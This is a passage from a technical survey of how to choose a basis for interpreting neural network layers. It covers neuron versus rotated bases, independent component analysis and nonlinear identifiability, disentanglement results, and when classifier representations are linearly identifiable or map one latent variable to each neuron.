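Studies so far have compared neurons with different alternatives and used different measures. Neurons were easier to interpret than random directions in AlexNet, but harder to interpret than learned directions when people judged top images. In Llama, circuits built from neurons were similar in size to those built from sparse autoencoder features. A fair test would compare several bases for the same layer, measuring both how easy their directions are to interpret and their causal effects.

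One of those bases should be a random rotation of the neurons. Rotating the activations after the nonlinear function would keep all the information and the same number of units. It would also take little extra computation, since the researchers would only have to rotate the activations and gradients they already calculate. MLP outputs are not a good substitute, because a layer has far fewer of them than neurons and the matrix that produces them is not a rotation.

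Suppose one neuron's activation differs by 4 between two sentences and has a gradient of 1, while a second neuron's difference and gradient are both 0. Their estimated effects, the difference times the gradient, are 4 and 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both units have a difference of 2.83 and a gradient of 0.71, so each has an effect of 2. The total is the same, but the circuit now needs two units. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, a random rotation would probably spread the effects over thousands of units, so circuits made of neurons should be much smaller. If they weren't, Arora and colleagues' small circuits would be little evidence about neurons in particular.

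A rotation chosen to concentrate the effects as much as possible would be a harder test for the neuron basis. It would change only the directions, whereas sparse autoencoders also use more directions than there are neurons and leave part of the activation unreconstructed. Researchers would have to choose the rotation on one set of tasks and test it on others, because with enough freedom they could find a rotation that makes almost any single task look simple. The comparison should also use the attribution method that works best for each basis.

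To compare how readable units are, raters should not know which basis each unit comes from. They could describe a unit from one set of texts, then use the description to predict its activations on new texts, drawn from the whole range of activations. They should also predict how changing the unit affects the model's output. The units should be a random sample of those that affect the output, so that researchers can't pick the ones with the clearest descriptions. The sample should also cover the same share of each basis's total effect. Otherwise, a direction that responds only to dogs could score better than a neuron that responds to dogs and buses, simply because it leaves out the buses.

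If the chosen rotation did clearly better on both predictions, neurons would not be the best basis even among bases of the same size. If it did no better, that would be a strong reason to start with the neurons, at least in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron.

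## What independent component analysis can and cannot recover

We might prefer one basis to another because it is more readable or because of its causal effects. A third possible reason is that the data determines the right directions, so anyone who analysed enough of it would find the same ones. Statisticians studied this problem long before neural networks were common. They assume that unobserved quantities, called latent variables, generated the data, and ask when the data contains enough information to recover them.

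### What "identifiable" means

A statistical model is a set of possible explanations, each of which predicts a probability distribution for the data. If θ stands for the parameters of one explanation and P(θ) for the distribution it predicts, the model is identifiable when

P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂.

If a model is identifiable, two different explanations never predict exactly the same data. If they did, we couldn't tell which was correct even with unlimited data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to fit it. A better algorithm therefore can't help if the model isn't identifiable.

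They illustrate this with a coin. If we toss a real coin often enough, we learn its probability of heads, so a model with that probability as its only parameter is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 give 69% heads, and so do a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. We can learn the ratio from the tosses, but we can't distinguish between these two settings however many tosses we see. So μ and σ are identifiable only up to multiplying both by the same positive number.

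A model is identifiable up to an ambiguity if all the explanations that fit the data perfectly differ only by that ambiguity. Two kinds of ambiguity matter for choosing a basis. If latent variables are identifiable up to permutation, we can recover each variable, but not their order, scale or sign. If they are only linearly identifiable, we can recover them only up to an unknown linear transformation, so every choice of axes fits the data equally well.

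### Unmixing two voices

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the best-known method for recovering latent variables one by one. Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people talking at a party while two microphones record them. Each microphone picks up a different weighted sum of the voices. In matrix form, the recordings are

x = As,

where s lists the voices, or "sources", and A is the mixing matrix. We observe only x and want to find both A and s. ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so that knowing one tells us nothing about the others. In its basic form it also assumes that there are as many recordings as sources and that A is invertible. (Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions need a separate theory.)

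Independent component analysis can't recover the order, scale or sign of the sources. Reordering the sources along with their columns in A gives the same recordings, as does doubling a source and halving its column, or flipping the sign of both. By convention, each source has mean 0 and variance 1.

Correlations narrow down A but don't fully determine it. We can always transform the recordings linearly so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the unknown part of A is then an orthogonal matrix. The remaining question is again whether anything singles out one rotation.

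If the sources are Gaussian, meaning that they follow bell curves, nothing does. The joint density of two such sources is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

The joint density of independent Gaussian sources with zero mean and equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is round and looks the same after any rotation. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the recordings contain no other information about the mixing matrix A. With ten sources, A has 100 unknown entries, but the recordings have only 55 distinct variances and covariances. Specifying a rotation in ten dimensions takes 45 numbers, which is exactly how many are missing.

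### Why other distributions reveal the axes

Now suppose that both sources are uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, which gives them variance 1. The points fill a square whose sides are parallel to the source axes. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram with sides along the columns of A, so we could read the columns off a plot. Rotating the original square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is at its maximum the other has to be 0.

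Most sources aren't uniform, so ICA needs a more general way to find the axes, such as measuring kurtosis. Elhage and colleagues calculated kurtosis across the coordinates of a single activation vector, whereas ICA calculates it across many data points along a single direction. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, excess kurtosis simplifies to E[y⁴] − 3. A uniform source has E[s⁴] = 1.8, so its excess kurtosis is −1.2.

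When we add independent variables, these values add, and multiplying a variable by a number multiplies its contribution by the fourth power of that number. Along a direction at angle θ from the first source axis, we measure (cos θ)s₁ + (sin θ)s₂. If both sources have excess kurtosis k, the mixture has excess kurtosis k(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). At 45 degrees, each fourth power is ¼, so the uniform sources give −0.6, half their value along the source axes. The table also includes Laplace-distributed sources, whose distribution has a sharp peak and long tails.

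| Angle from the first source | Uniform sources | Laplace sources | Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 15° | −1.05 | 2.63 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | 1.88 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90° | −1.2 | 3 | 0 |

For the first two kinds of source, kurtosis is furthest from 0 along the true axes. We can therefore find the sources without knowing A by searching for the directions where kurtosis is most extreme. This works because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, which is the idea behind the central limit theorem. The search fails for Gaussian sources because their kurtosis is 0 in every direction.

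### A proof for two sources

The kurtosis search is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that only the true axes give independent coordinates. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof of this for any number of sources, and it is simpler for two.

Suppose that rotating the sources gives new variables y₁ and y₂ that are also independent. Let c and d be the cosine and sine of the angle, so that s₁ = cy₁ + dy₂ and s₂ = −dy₁ + cy₂. The density of independent variables is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂). Because y₁ and y₂ are independent too, the same logarithm must also be a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂. Differentiating it first by y₁ and then by y₂ therefore gives zero:

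cd[g₁″(s₁) − g₂″(s₂)] = 0.

This equation holds if c or d is zero, in which case the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees and only swaps the sources or changes their signs. Otherwise, g₁″(s₁) must equal g₂″(s₂) for all values of s₁ and s₂. Since the two sources vary separately, both second derivatives must be constant, so both log densities are parabolas and both sources are Gaussian.

So two sources are identifiable up to order, scale and sign unless both are Gaussian. With more sources, at most one may be Gaussian. This proof assumes smooth densities, so it doesn't cover the uniform sources, but a more general theory that Darmois and Skitovich developed in the 1950s does.

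The distribution of the sources fixes the source axes unless it is Gaussian, much as a layer's activation function fixes the neuron axes unless it is linear. But the source axes need not coincide with the neuron axes.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Pixels are not weighted sums of the size, position and colour of the objects in a picture. A more realistic model is

x = f(s),

where f can be any smooth, invertible function. We can no longer hope to recover the scale of a source, since f could always undo a stretch that varies from one value to another. The best possible result is to recover each source up to order and a separate rescaling, which may be nonlinear.

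Independence is not enough even for that. In 1952 Darmois showed how to take any variable and construct a partner that is independent of it. Take height and weight, which are clearly related. For each person, calculate the percentage of people of the same height who weigh less. At every height, this percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so it is independent of height. Together, height and the percentile determine weight, so no information is lost. But we could equally have started with weight and used the height percentile among people of the same weight, or started with the sum of the two. In symbols, the partner of x₁ is

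z = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁),

the probability that x₂ falls below its observed value ξ₂, given the observed value ξ₁ of x₁.

For example, suppose that s₁ and s₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we choose their sum as the first new component. Among points with the same sum (up to 1), s₁ is uniform between 0 and that sum, so its percentile is s₁/(s₁ + s₂). The sum isn't uniform, but we can make it uniform by replacing it with its percentile, which is (s₁ + s₂)²/2 for sums up to 1. The formulas differ slightly for larger sums.

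| True sources | Sum | New components |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.32, 0.25) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | (0.5, 0.4) |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.125, 0.4) |

The new components are independent and uniform, like the true sources. But changing only the first source, from 0.2 to 0.4, changes both new components, and so does changing only the second, from 0.6 to 0.3. A researcher who saw only the data could not tell which pair was the real one. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, by independence alone, any observed variable could count as an independent component. Non-Gaussian sources don't help as they do in the linear case, because we can give the new components any distributions we like.

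Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised Darmois's construction in 1999. As Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, they showed that the solution is far from unique if the data has no structure over time, and proposed strongly restricting f to make it unique.

The false solutions can be quite simple. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) takes sources that fill a square evenly and twists the middle. Points more than 0.9 from the centre stay put, and points nearer the centre turn by an angle that depends on their distance from it. Each ring of points turns as a whole, so the square remains evenly filled and the new coordinates are still independent. With the paper's plotted settings, (0.3, 0.4) moves to about (0.44, −0.25).

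They constructed this example in response to a theorem by Wang and Jordan, who claimed in 2021 that latent variables are identifiable if every combination of their values can occur. Every combination occurs in both the original and the twisted square, so this condition can't be sufficient. Wang and Jordan later added another assumption.

### Twelve thousand models

By the late 2010s, many machine-learning researchers were trying to use unlabelled images to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each underlying factor, such as an object's shape or position, has its own coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any two or more independent sources with a density, infinitely many invertible transformations leave their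 joint distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every source. The original and transformed sources can produce the same images, so a representation learned from the images alone must fail to disentangle at least one of the two sets.

Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may still have structure that a method can exploit, if the method's assumptions match it. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder with a penalty that pushes the compressed numbers towards independent bell curves. They tried each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds at each strength.

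The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, runs with a bad setting often scored higher than runs with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as how well a model rebuilt the images, were little help. Choosing settings on one labelled data set and using them on another didn't help much either. The resulting models did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the data set stayed the same. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled on one score but not on another.

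### Using the order of the data

Darmois's construction treats the data points as separate draws in no particular order, but in ordered data such as recordings and videos, a source's past can help to identify it.

Even Gaussian sources are identifiable in the linear case if they change at different speeds. Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 with their own values one step earlier. The 45-degree mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are independent at any one moment, but the correlation between the first mixture now and the second one step earlier is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. It would be 0 for independent sources, so these must be mixtures. If both sources had a correlation of 0.9 with their own past, the mixtures would also give 0, and this test could not tell them from the sources.

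The same idea works when f is nonlinear. Darmois's percentile is independent of the first component at the same moment, but it need not be independent of that component's past. Real sources must be independent at every time lag, which adds many more constraints. The first proof, in 2014, required every source to have its own pattern of correlation over time. Hyvärinen and Morioka removed this requirement in 2017. They assumed that the sources are independent of each other, that each depends strongly enough on its own past, and that they are sufficiently non-Gaussian. They proved that the sources can then be recovered, except for their order and a function applied to each source that always rises or always falls.

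### Using labels for changing conditions

Another approach uses data from several known conditions. The sources are independent within each condition, but their distributions change between conditions. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe recordings divided into time segments, but the conditions can come from any observed "auxiliary" variable, such as the patient in a medical study or the country in an international one.

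A sketch of the proof shows what the labels contribute. In segment τ, suppose the log density of source i, ignoring constants, is

bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ(τ, i) qᵢ(sᵢ),

where only the number λ changes between segments. If a Gaussian source changes only in variance, for example, qᵢ(sᵢ) is sᵢ². The log density of the observed data is the sum of these terms over all sources, plus a correction for how f stretches space. Neither bᵢ nor the correction depends on the segment. Subtracting the log density in segment 0 from the one in segment τ therefore removes both, along with the most troublesome effects of the unknown function f, and leaves

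Σᵢ [λ(τ, i) − λ(0, i)] qᵢ(sᵢ).

Any two models that fit the data must agree on this sum for every segment. With n sources and n + 1 sufficiently different segments, there are n equations, which is enough to show that each model's q values are a linear transformation of the other's. The nonlinear problem has become a linear one, and ordinary ICA can solve it if the q values are also independent over the whole data set. (Later proofs don't need that last condition.)

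This recovers a function of each source, qᵢ(sᵢ), which isn't always the source itself. If only the variances change, we get sᵢ² and can't tell a source value of 2 from −2. Later work also allows the sources to depend on each other, if the dependence stays the same in every condition. The main practical difficulty is finding a label that changes each source's distribution in a sufficiently different way.

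### Restricting how sources affect the data

If neither time nor labels are available, we can restrict f. Recent theorems do this by constraining the Jacobian of f, the matrix of rates at which each observed variable changes with each source. Each column describes how one source affects all the observed variables.

One restriction requires these columns to be perpendicular at every point. The columns' lengths must be free to vary, because if they were all 1, f could only rotate, reflect and shift the sources. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) notes that earlier results for perpendicular columns were only local, which leaves open whether a quite different solution fits equally well.

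In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) prove that sources can be recovered globally, up to order and a separate rescaling of each. The proof assumes perpendicular influences and some technical conditions, including one that excludes effects visible only when several sources vary together. The sources must also either be independent, with at most one Gaussian, or be able to take every combination of values within a bounded range. In the second case, they can be strongly correlated.

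The condition on combinations is needed because perpendicular influences alone don't fix the coordinates. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a rectangular field. We could describe its position by x and y, or by its distance and angle from a fixed point. Moving the ball outwards is perpendicular to moving it around the point, so both descriptions have perpendicular influences. But every combination of x and y lies on the field, while some combinations of distance and angle lie outside it, so only x and y meet the condition. On a field shaped like a piece of a ring, distance and angle would meet it instead. The range of the data also mattered in Dorrell and colleagues' energy argument, where cutting the corners off a square could let neurons use less energy by mixing factors.

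Simon and colleagues' paper doesn't contradict the impossibility results, although its title is phrased as a challenge to them. Darmois's construction and the whirlpool still produce independent coordinates with the right distributions, but these coordinates fail the new test because their influences are generally not perpendicular.

In experiments with three, six or nine sources, Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on data that met their assumptions. Models trained to have perpendicular influences often recovered the sources almost perfectly, even when the sources were dependent. Models without this restriction fitted the data equally well but consistently failed to recover the sources.

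Simon and colleagues also offer an explanation for why VAEs sometimes succeed. The usual VAE treats the uncertainty in each latent number separately, and earlier work had proved that this encourages the latent numbers to influence the output in perpendicular directions. When Simon and colleagues used a more flexible treatment of uncertainty, a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on one set of images and from 0.53 to 0.18 on another, although the pressure towards independence remained. This is good evidence that the pressure towards independence was not enough to explain the VAE's success.

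But real data may not meet the assumption that influences are perpendicular, and whether they do depends on the units of measurement. Suppose two sources affect two observed variables through the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we record the first variable in units half as large, its values double and the columns become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular.

### Which sources affect which variables

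Changing units doesn't turn a zero into a nonzero number, so another group of theorems relies on which sources affect which observed variables. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) look for a model that fits the data with as few of these connections as possible.

Suppose the first observed variable depends on sources 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 2 and 3. The first two variables share only source 1, and the other sources can be singled out in the same way. Under Zheng and colleagues' assumptions, this is enough to recover all three sources up to order and a separate rescaling of each. There can be many true connections, as long as they differ enough between variables. If every variable depended on every source, the pattern of connections could not be used to distinguish the sources.

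When the pattern is less informative, the theorem still lets us recover groups of sources. If one set of variables depends on sources 1, 2 and 3 and another on 3, 4 and 5, we can separate source 3, the pair 1 and 2, and the pair 4 and 5 from one another, but not the sources within each pair. The proof also requires each variable's response to the sources to change enough from point to point. A linear f doesn't meet this requirement if any variable depends on more than one source, so the theorem doesn't replace ordinary ICA.

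Zheng and colleagues compared penalising connections with penalising active latent values, as sparse autoencoders do. On one image dataset, penalising connections raised a VAE's disentanglement score from 0.48 to 0.58, while penalising active values left it at 0.48. Penalising connections also scored higher in most other comparisons, but each average came from only three runs and many of the differences were small.

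*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) also defines factors by how they act on the data and places almost no restrictions on their distribution. In the simplest case, each factor affects its own set of pixels, as separate objects in a picture might. A factor can consist of several numbers, such as an object's height and width. The theorem separates the factors but does not determine the coordinates within each one. A weaker condition allows the sets to overlap, as they can with shadows and partly hidden objects, as long as no set contains another. It comes with extra requirements, for example that the learned model has no more connections than the true one.

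Nguyen and Fu assume that the sources affect the observed variables in sufficiently diverse ways. They choose the model whose Jacobian columns span the largest volume, subject to a limit on the total influence on each variable. There must be at least twice as many observed variables as sources, and each source must dominate at least two variables, raising one and lowering another. Under these conditions, they recover each source up to the usual ambiguities, even if the sources are dependent and every source affects every variable. These conditions seem most plausible for data such as images, which have many more pixels than underlying factors.

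Researchers can now choose from many sets of assumptions, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it is rarely possible to check whether a given set holds in practice. The false solutions fit the data as well as the true one, so a good fit doesn't show that the assumptions are correct.

### From the causes of data to neurons

All these theorems are about the causes of data. In x = f(s), x is an image or a recording and s is what produced it. A network trained for some other purpose doesn't have to represent s at all. A network that only has to identify an object's shape can discard its colour, even if colour is an identifiable source of the images. If the network does keep both, the theorems don't guarantee that separate neurons will represent shape and colour.

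We could treat a layer's activation vectors as the data instead. In the cat-and-car network, the activations are (c + r, c). If cats and cars occur independently and their strengths aren't Gaussian, linear ICA recovers c and r even though the first neuron mixes them. Rotating the activations first doesn't change the result, so ICA can find a basis for a layer without treating the neuron axes as special.

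But this basis depends on which inputs we use. If cats often appeared next to cars, c and r would no longer be independent, and ICA could return other directions even if the network's weights stayed the same. Like any method that looks only at activations, ICA may also find directions that later layers don't use. Hyvärinen and colleagues list the identifiability of a network's intermediate layers as a question for future research. They also note that the components of nonlinear ICA are often very difficult to interpret.

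## What the theory says about trained networks

Identifiability theory was first developed to study the causes of data, but some of its methods also apply to networks trained to predict labels or words. If two such networks, trained separately, make exactly the same predictions, their activations can still differ, but the theory limits how much they can differ in the last layer.

### Two models with the same predictions

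Most classifiers and language models end in the same way. The last layer turns an input x into a representation f(x), a vector of M numbers, and every possible label y has its own vector of weights, g(y). In a language model, the labels are tokens. A label's score is the dot product f(x) · g(y), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

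where the sum runs over all labels y′.

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that such models are linearly identifiable. Their proof compares the probabilities of two labels, A and B. Dividing one by the other cancels the sum, which leaves

log [p(A | x) / p(B | x)] = f(x) · (g(A) − g(B)).

If a second model, with representation f′ and label vectors g′, gives the same probabilities, then

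f′(x) · (g′(A) − g′(B)) = f(x) · (g(A) − g(B)).

Each pair of labels gives one such equation. We can take M pairs and make the differences g(A) − g(B) the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences the columns of L′. The equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), so if L′ is invertible,

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x).

The matrix that multiplies f(x) is the same for every input, so the two representations differ only by a linear transformation, however complicated the earlier layers are.

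Here is an example with three labels, where c and r are the strengths of "cat" and "car" in a photograph.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | (c, r) | (c + r, r) |
| Weights for "cat" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Weights for "car" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Weights for "neither" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both models give the labels scores of c, r and 0. For c = 2 and r = 1, both predict "cat" with 67% probability, "car" with 24% and "neither" with 9%. We cannot tell from their predictions that only Model 1 has one feature per neuron.

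The proof requires M pairs of labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. Meeting it takes at least M + 1 labels. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so it has more than enough labels. The image classifier ResNet50 has 2,048 dimensions in its last layer but only 1,000 classes, so the proof doesn't cover it.

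Roeder and colleagues also compared trained models, using a score that is 1 when one representation is a linear transformation of the other. In image models trained on CIFAR-10, the score rose as they added data or made the layers wider. They then ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2. The last layers matched each other better than earlier layers did, as the theory suggests.

### What carries over between models

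A linear match lets us translate directions between models, but a direction we read along translates differently from one we add. In Model 1, we read the strength of "cat" along (1, 0) and raise it by adding (1, 0). In Model 2, we read it along (1, −1) but still raise it by adding (1, 0).

The angles between features can also differ between two models that make identical predictions. In Model 1, adding "cat" and adding "car" change the activations in perpendicular directions. In Model 2, those directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

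The theorem weakly supports interpreting directions rather than single neurons. If a weighted sum of one model's activations tracks a property, some weighted sum in the other model tracks it equally well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for single neurons. It also gives no reason to prefer one set of directions over another. It only shows that predictions don't fix the axes, so if training does fix them, the cause must be something else, such as the activation function, a penalty on the weights or the optimizer.

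*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed the diversity condition and the requirement that both models have the same number of dimensions. Its theorem matches only the parts of the representations that affect the predictions. If we add a third number q to the representation and every label gives it the same weight, q changes all the scores by the same amount and softmax cancels it. So q could be any function of the input, even a nonlinear one. In ResNet50, at most 999 dimensions can affect the predictions, and the theorem leaves the rest unconstrained.

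Marconato and colleagues used this result to explain why different language models have so many linear properties in common. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". If we ignore parts of the vectors that don't affect predictions, the differences are parallel exactly when

log [p(easy) / p(easiest)] = β log [p(lucky) / p(luckiest)]

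in every context, for some fixed nonzero number β. This is a statement about the model's predictions, so any model with the same predictions must have the same property.

A similar theorem holds for linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations trained to detect a property. For example, a probe on the representation of a passage alone might reproduce the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when the passage is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" Among models that make the same predictions, either all have such a probe or none do, provided the probe uses only the parts of the representation that affect predictions.

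But a shared linear property need not be meaningful. Marconato and colleagues point out that the differences between representations of random strings of characters could also be parallel if the probabilities had the right symmetry. They also list reasons why real models may not meet their assumptions. A model may be too small to match the true distribution of text, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero, even though some sequences never occur.

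### Recovering the causes of the data

These theorems compare one model with another. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a classifier with the latent variables that produced its data.

The theory assumes that the latent variables form a vector z of length 1, so z lies on a sphere. Each class c has a central point v on that sphere, and the latent vectors of its examples cluster around v with probability density proportional to exp(κ v · z). A larger κ makes the clusters tighter. A continuous function then maps each z to an input, and never maps two values of z to the same input.

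If all classes are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the probability of class c given z is proportional to exp(κ v · z). This has the same form as a softmax output, with z in place of f(x), so the true latent variables can be treated as the last layer of another model with the same predictions. By the log-ratio argument, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible loss must represent z up to a linear transformation.

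In theory, a network trained only on class labels would also recover everything else about its inputs. This result assumes that the class centres spread out in every dimension, so that every latent variable affects the class. Under that assumption, the labels can be nearly meaningless, and a version of the theorem covers networks trained to give every image its own label.

In simulations with five latent variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the representation accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the latent variables. This fell to 82.1% with 20 latent variables, and to 65.5% with five and very tight clusters.

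Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in computer-generated images, then used a linear map to predict other properties from the activations. In one data set, the correlation between the predicted and true angle of the object was 0.93, compared with 0.04 when they predicted it from the pixels. The network therefore makes the angle much easier to predict with a linear map, but training may not be the reason, because an untrained network might do the same. For photographs, they did include untrained networks, and the trained ones did better on most properties. A few properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark, could be predicted without training.

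Language fits the spherical model badly, because many of the concepts behind a text are categories. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume instead that a set of discrete concepts generates both the text so far and the next token. They prove that the last representation of an ideal language model is approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(concepts | x)] + b.

The brackets contain a list of the log probabilities of every combination of concepts, given the text x. This fits well with the linear representation hypothesis. If the concepts are independent given the text, the probability of a combination is the product of the individual concepts' probabilities. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and each concept adds its own term to the representation.

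However, the matrix A usually can't be inverted. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while a language model's representation has at most thousands of numbers, so the representation doesn't determine the whole list. The theorem also requires that the next token give very little information about the concepts, unless the text and the next token together determine them exactly. Liu and colleagues consider this requirement natural because each concept can produce many tokens, but it seems doubtful for informative words such as names.

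### Nearly equal predictions

Two trained models never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations.

The proof of linear identifiability relies on log-ratios between label probabilities, but the training loss hardly depends on these ratios when the labels are unlikely. Suppose one model gives three labels probabilities of 0.998, 0.0015 and 0.0005, and another gives them 0.998, 0.0005 and 0.0015. Their KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is only about 0.001. Yet the log-ratio between the two unlikely labels is 1.10 in the first model and −1.10 in the second.

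Nielsen and colleagues used this to construct pairs of models whose representations group the inputs into the same clusters but arrange the clusters in a different order. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident, and their predictions become almost identical while their representations do not change.

| Length of the label vectors | KL divergence | Linear match between representations |
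|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Something similar happened in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional last layer. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but the linear match was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the networks' predictions differed considerably, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also nearly force the classes into a ring, where each has only two neighbours, while ordinary classifiers have far more dimensions in which to arrange them.

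Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance between predictions, which gives weight to the log-probabilities of unlikely labels. A small distance by this measure does guarantee similar representations. For a two-dimensional layer, however, the guarantee is informative only when the distance is below 0.25, and the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. In simulations, wider networks were closer together by this measure and had more similar representations. Larger networks may therefore have more similar representations in practice, as they did in Roeder and colleagues' experiments.

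### Enough neurons and too few

Even a perfect linear match doesn't determine the axes, so identifying them requires further assumptions. Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, use several prediction tasks. In each task, some latent variables cause the quantity to be predicted and others are effects of it, and which are causes and which are effects varies between tasks. They prove that this is enough to recover the latent variables individually. But a separate model recovers them after training, so the result doesn't show that each variable corresponds to a single neuron.

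Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a classifier's neurons will match the latent variables. In their set-up, n latent variables z produce an input through a continuous, invertible function, and the true label probabilities are softmax(W\*z). These probabilities depend on n′ independent weighted sums of the latent variables, where n′ is the rank of W\* after subtracting its average row from every row. There may be only a few such sums. The network has m neurons in its last hidden layer, followed by a linear readout U and softmax.

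If m is at least n′, every network with the lowest possible loss has the representation

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\*.

The part that affects the predictions, Az, is linear in the latent variables. The other part, ν(z), can be nonlinear because it has no effect on the readout's output. A network with enough neurons can reproduce the true probabilities exactly, so the best network must do so, and the theorem then follows from the log-ratio argument. Unlike Reizinger and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't require the latent variables to lie on a sphere.

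If m is smaller than n′, the best representation is generally nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt prove this by contradiction, assuming that a linear representation Az is the best. With too few neurons, A maps some changes in the latent variables to zero, so the network's predictions stay the same while the true probabilities change. If Az were the best, no small local change to the representation could reduce the loss. They show that this condition holds only if every label has the same readout weights, in which case the network always gives all labels equal probability. Even a slightly informative linear representation does better, so Az can't be the best.

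Their simulations agree with the theory. With n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders had lower error than linear ones when the representation had two, four or six neurons. Both had almost no error when it had eight or ten neurons.

This complicates the usual account of superposition, because a classifier with too few neurons should represent the latent variables nonlinearly. But the theorem doesn't establish how nonlinear the representation should be, and it assumes that the latent variables fill a solid region of space. If at most three of 16 variables are ever active, their possible values lie on thin slices of the space, and the theorem doesn't apply.

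### One latent variable per neuron

Zhou and Klindt's next theorem gives conditions under which each neuron represents exactly one latent variable. It assumes that the class is chosen first and determines how likely different latent values are, as when someone thinks of a digit and then writes it. Within each class, the latent variables are independent and follow exponential distributions, so they are never negative and large values are rare. The theorem also assumes that all classes are equally common and that the product of the latent variables' averages is the same in every class.

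There must also be exactly as many neurons as latent variables (m = n = n′), and activations can't be negative. Several networks may then reach the lowest possible loss. Among those with the same total variance within classes, Zhou and Klindt choose the one with the lowest energy, meaning the smallest average squared activation. In that network, each neuron's activation is a positive multiple of a single latent variable.

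Exact capacity leaves no room for ν(z), so the representation is Az with an invertible A. Since neither the latent variables nor the activations can be negative, A has no negative entries. If C is the total variance within classes, the energy is

2C + 2 Σⱼ Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₖ₎ AⱼᵢAⱼₖ E[rᵢrₖ],

where j runs over neurons, i and k over pairs of latent variables, and rᵢ is the average of latent variable i within a class. Every term of the sum is zero or positive, and the sum vanishes only if no neuron mixes two latent variables.

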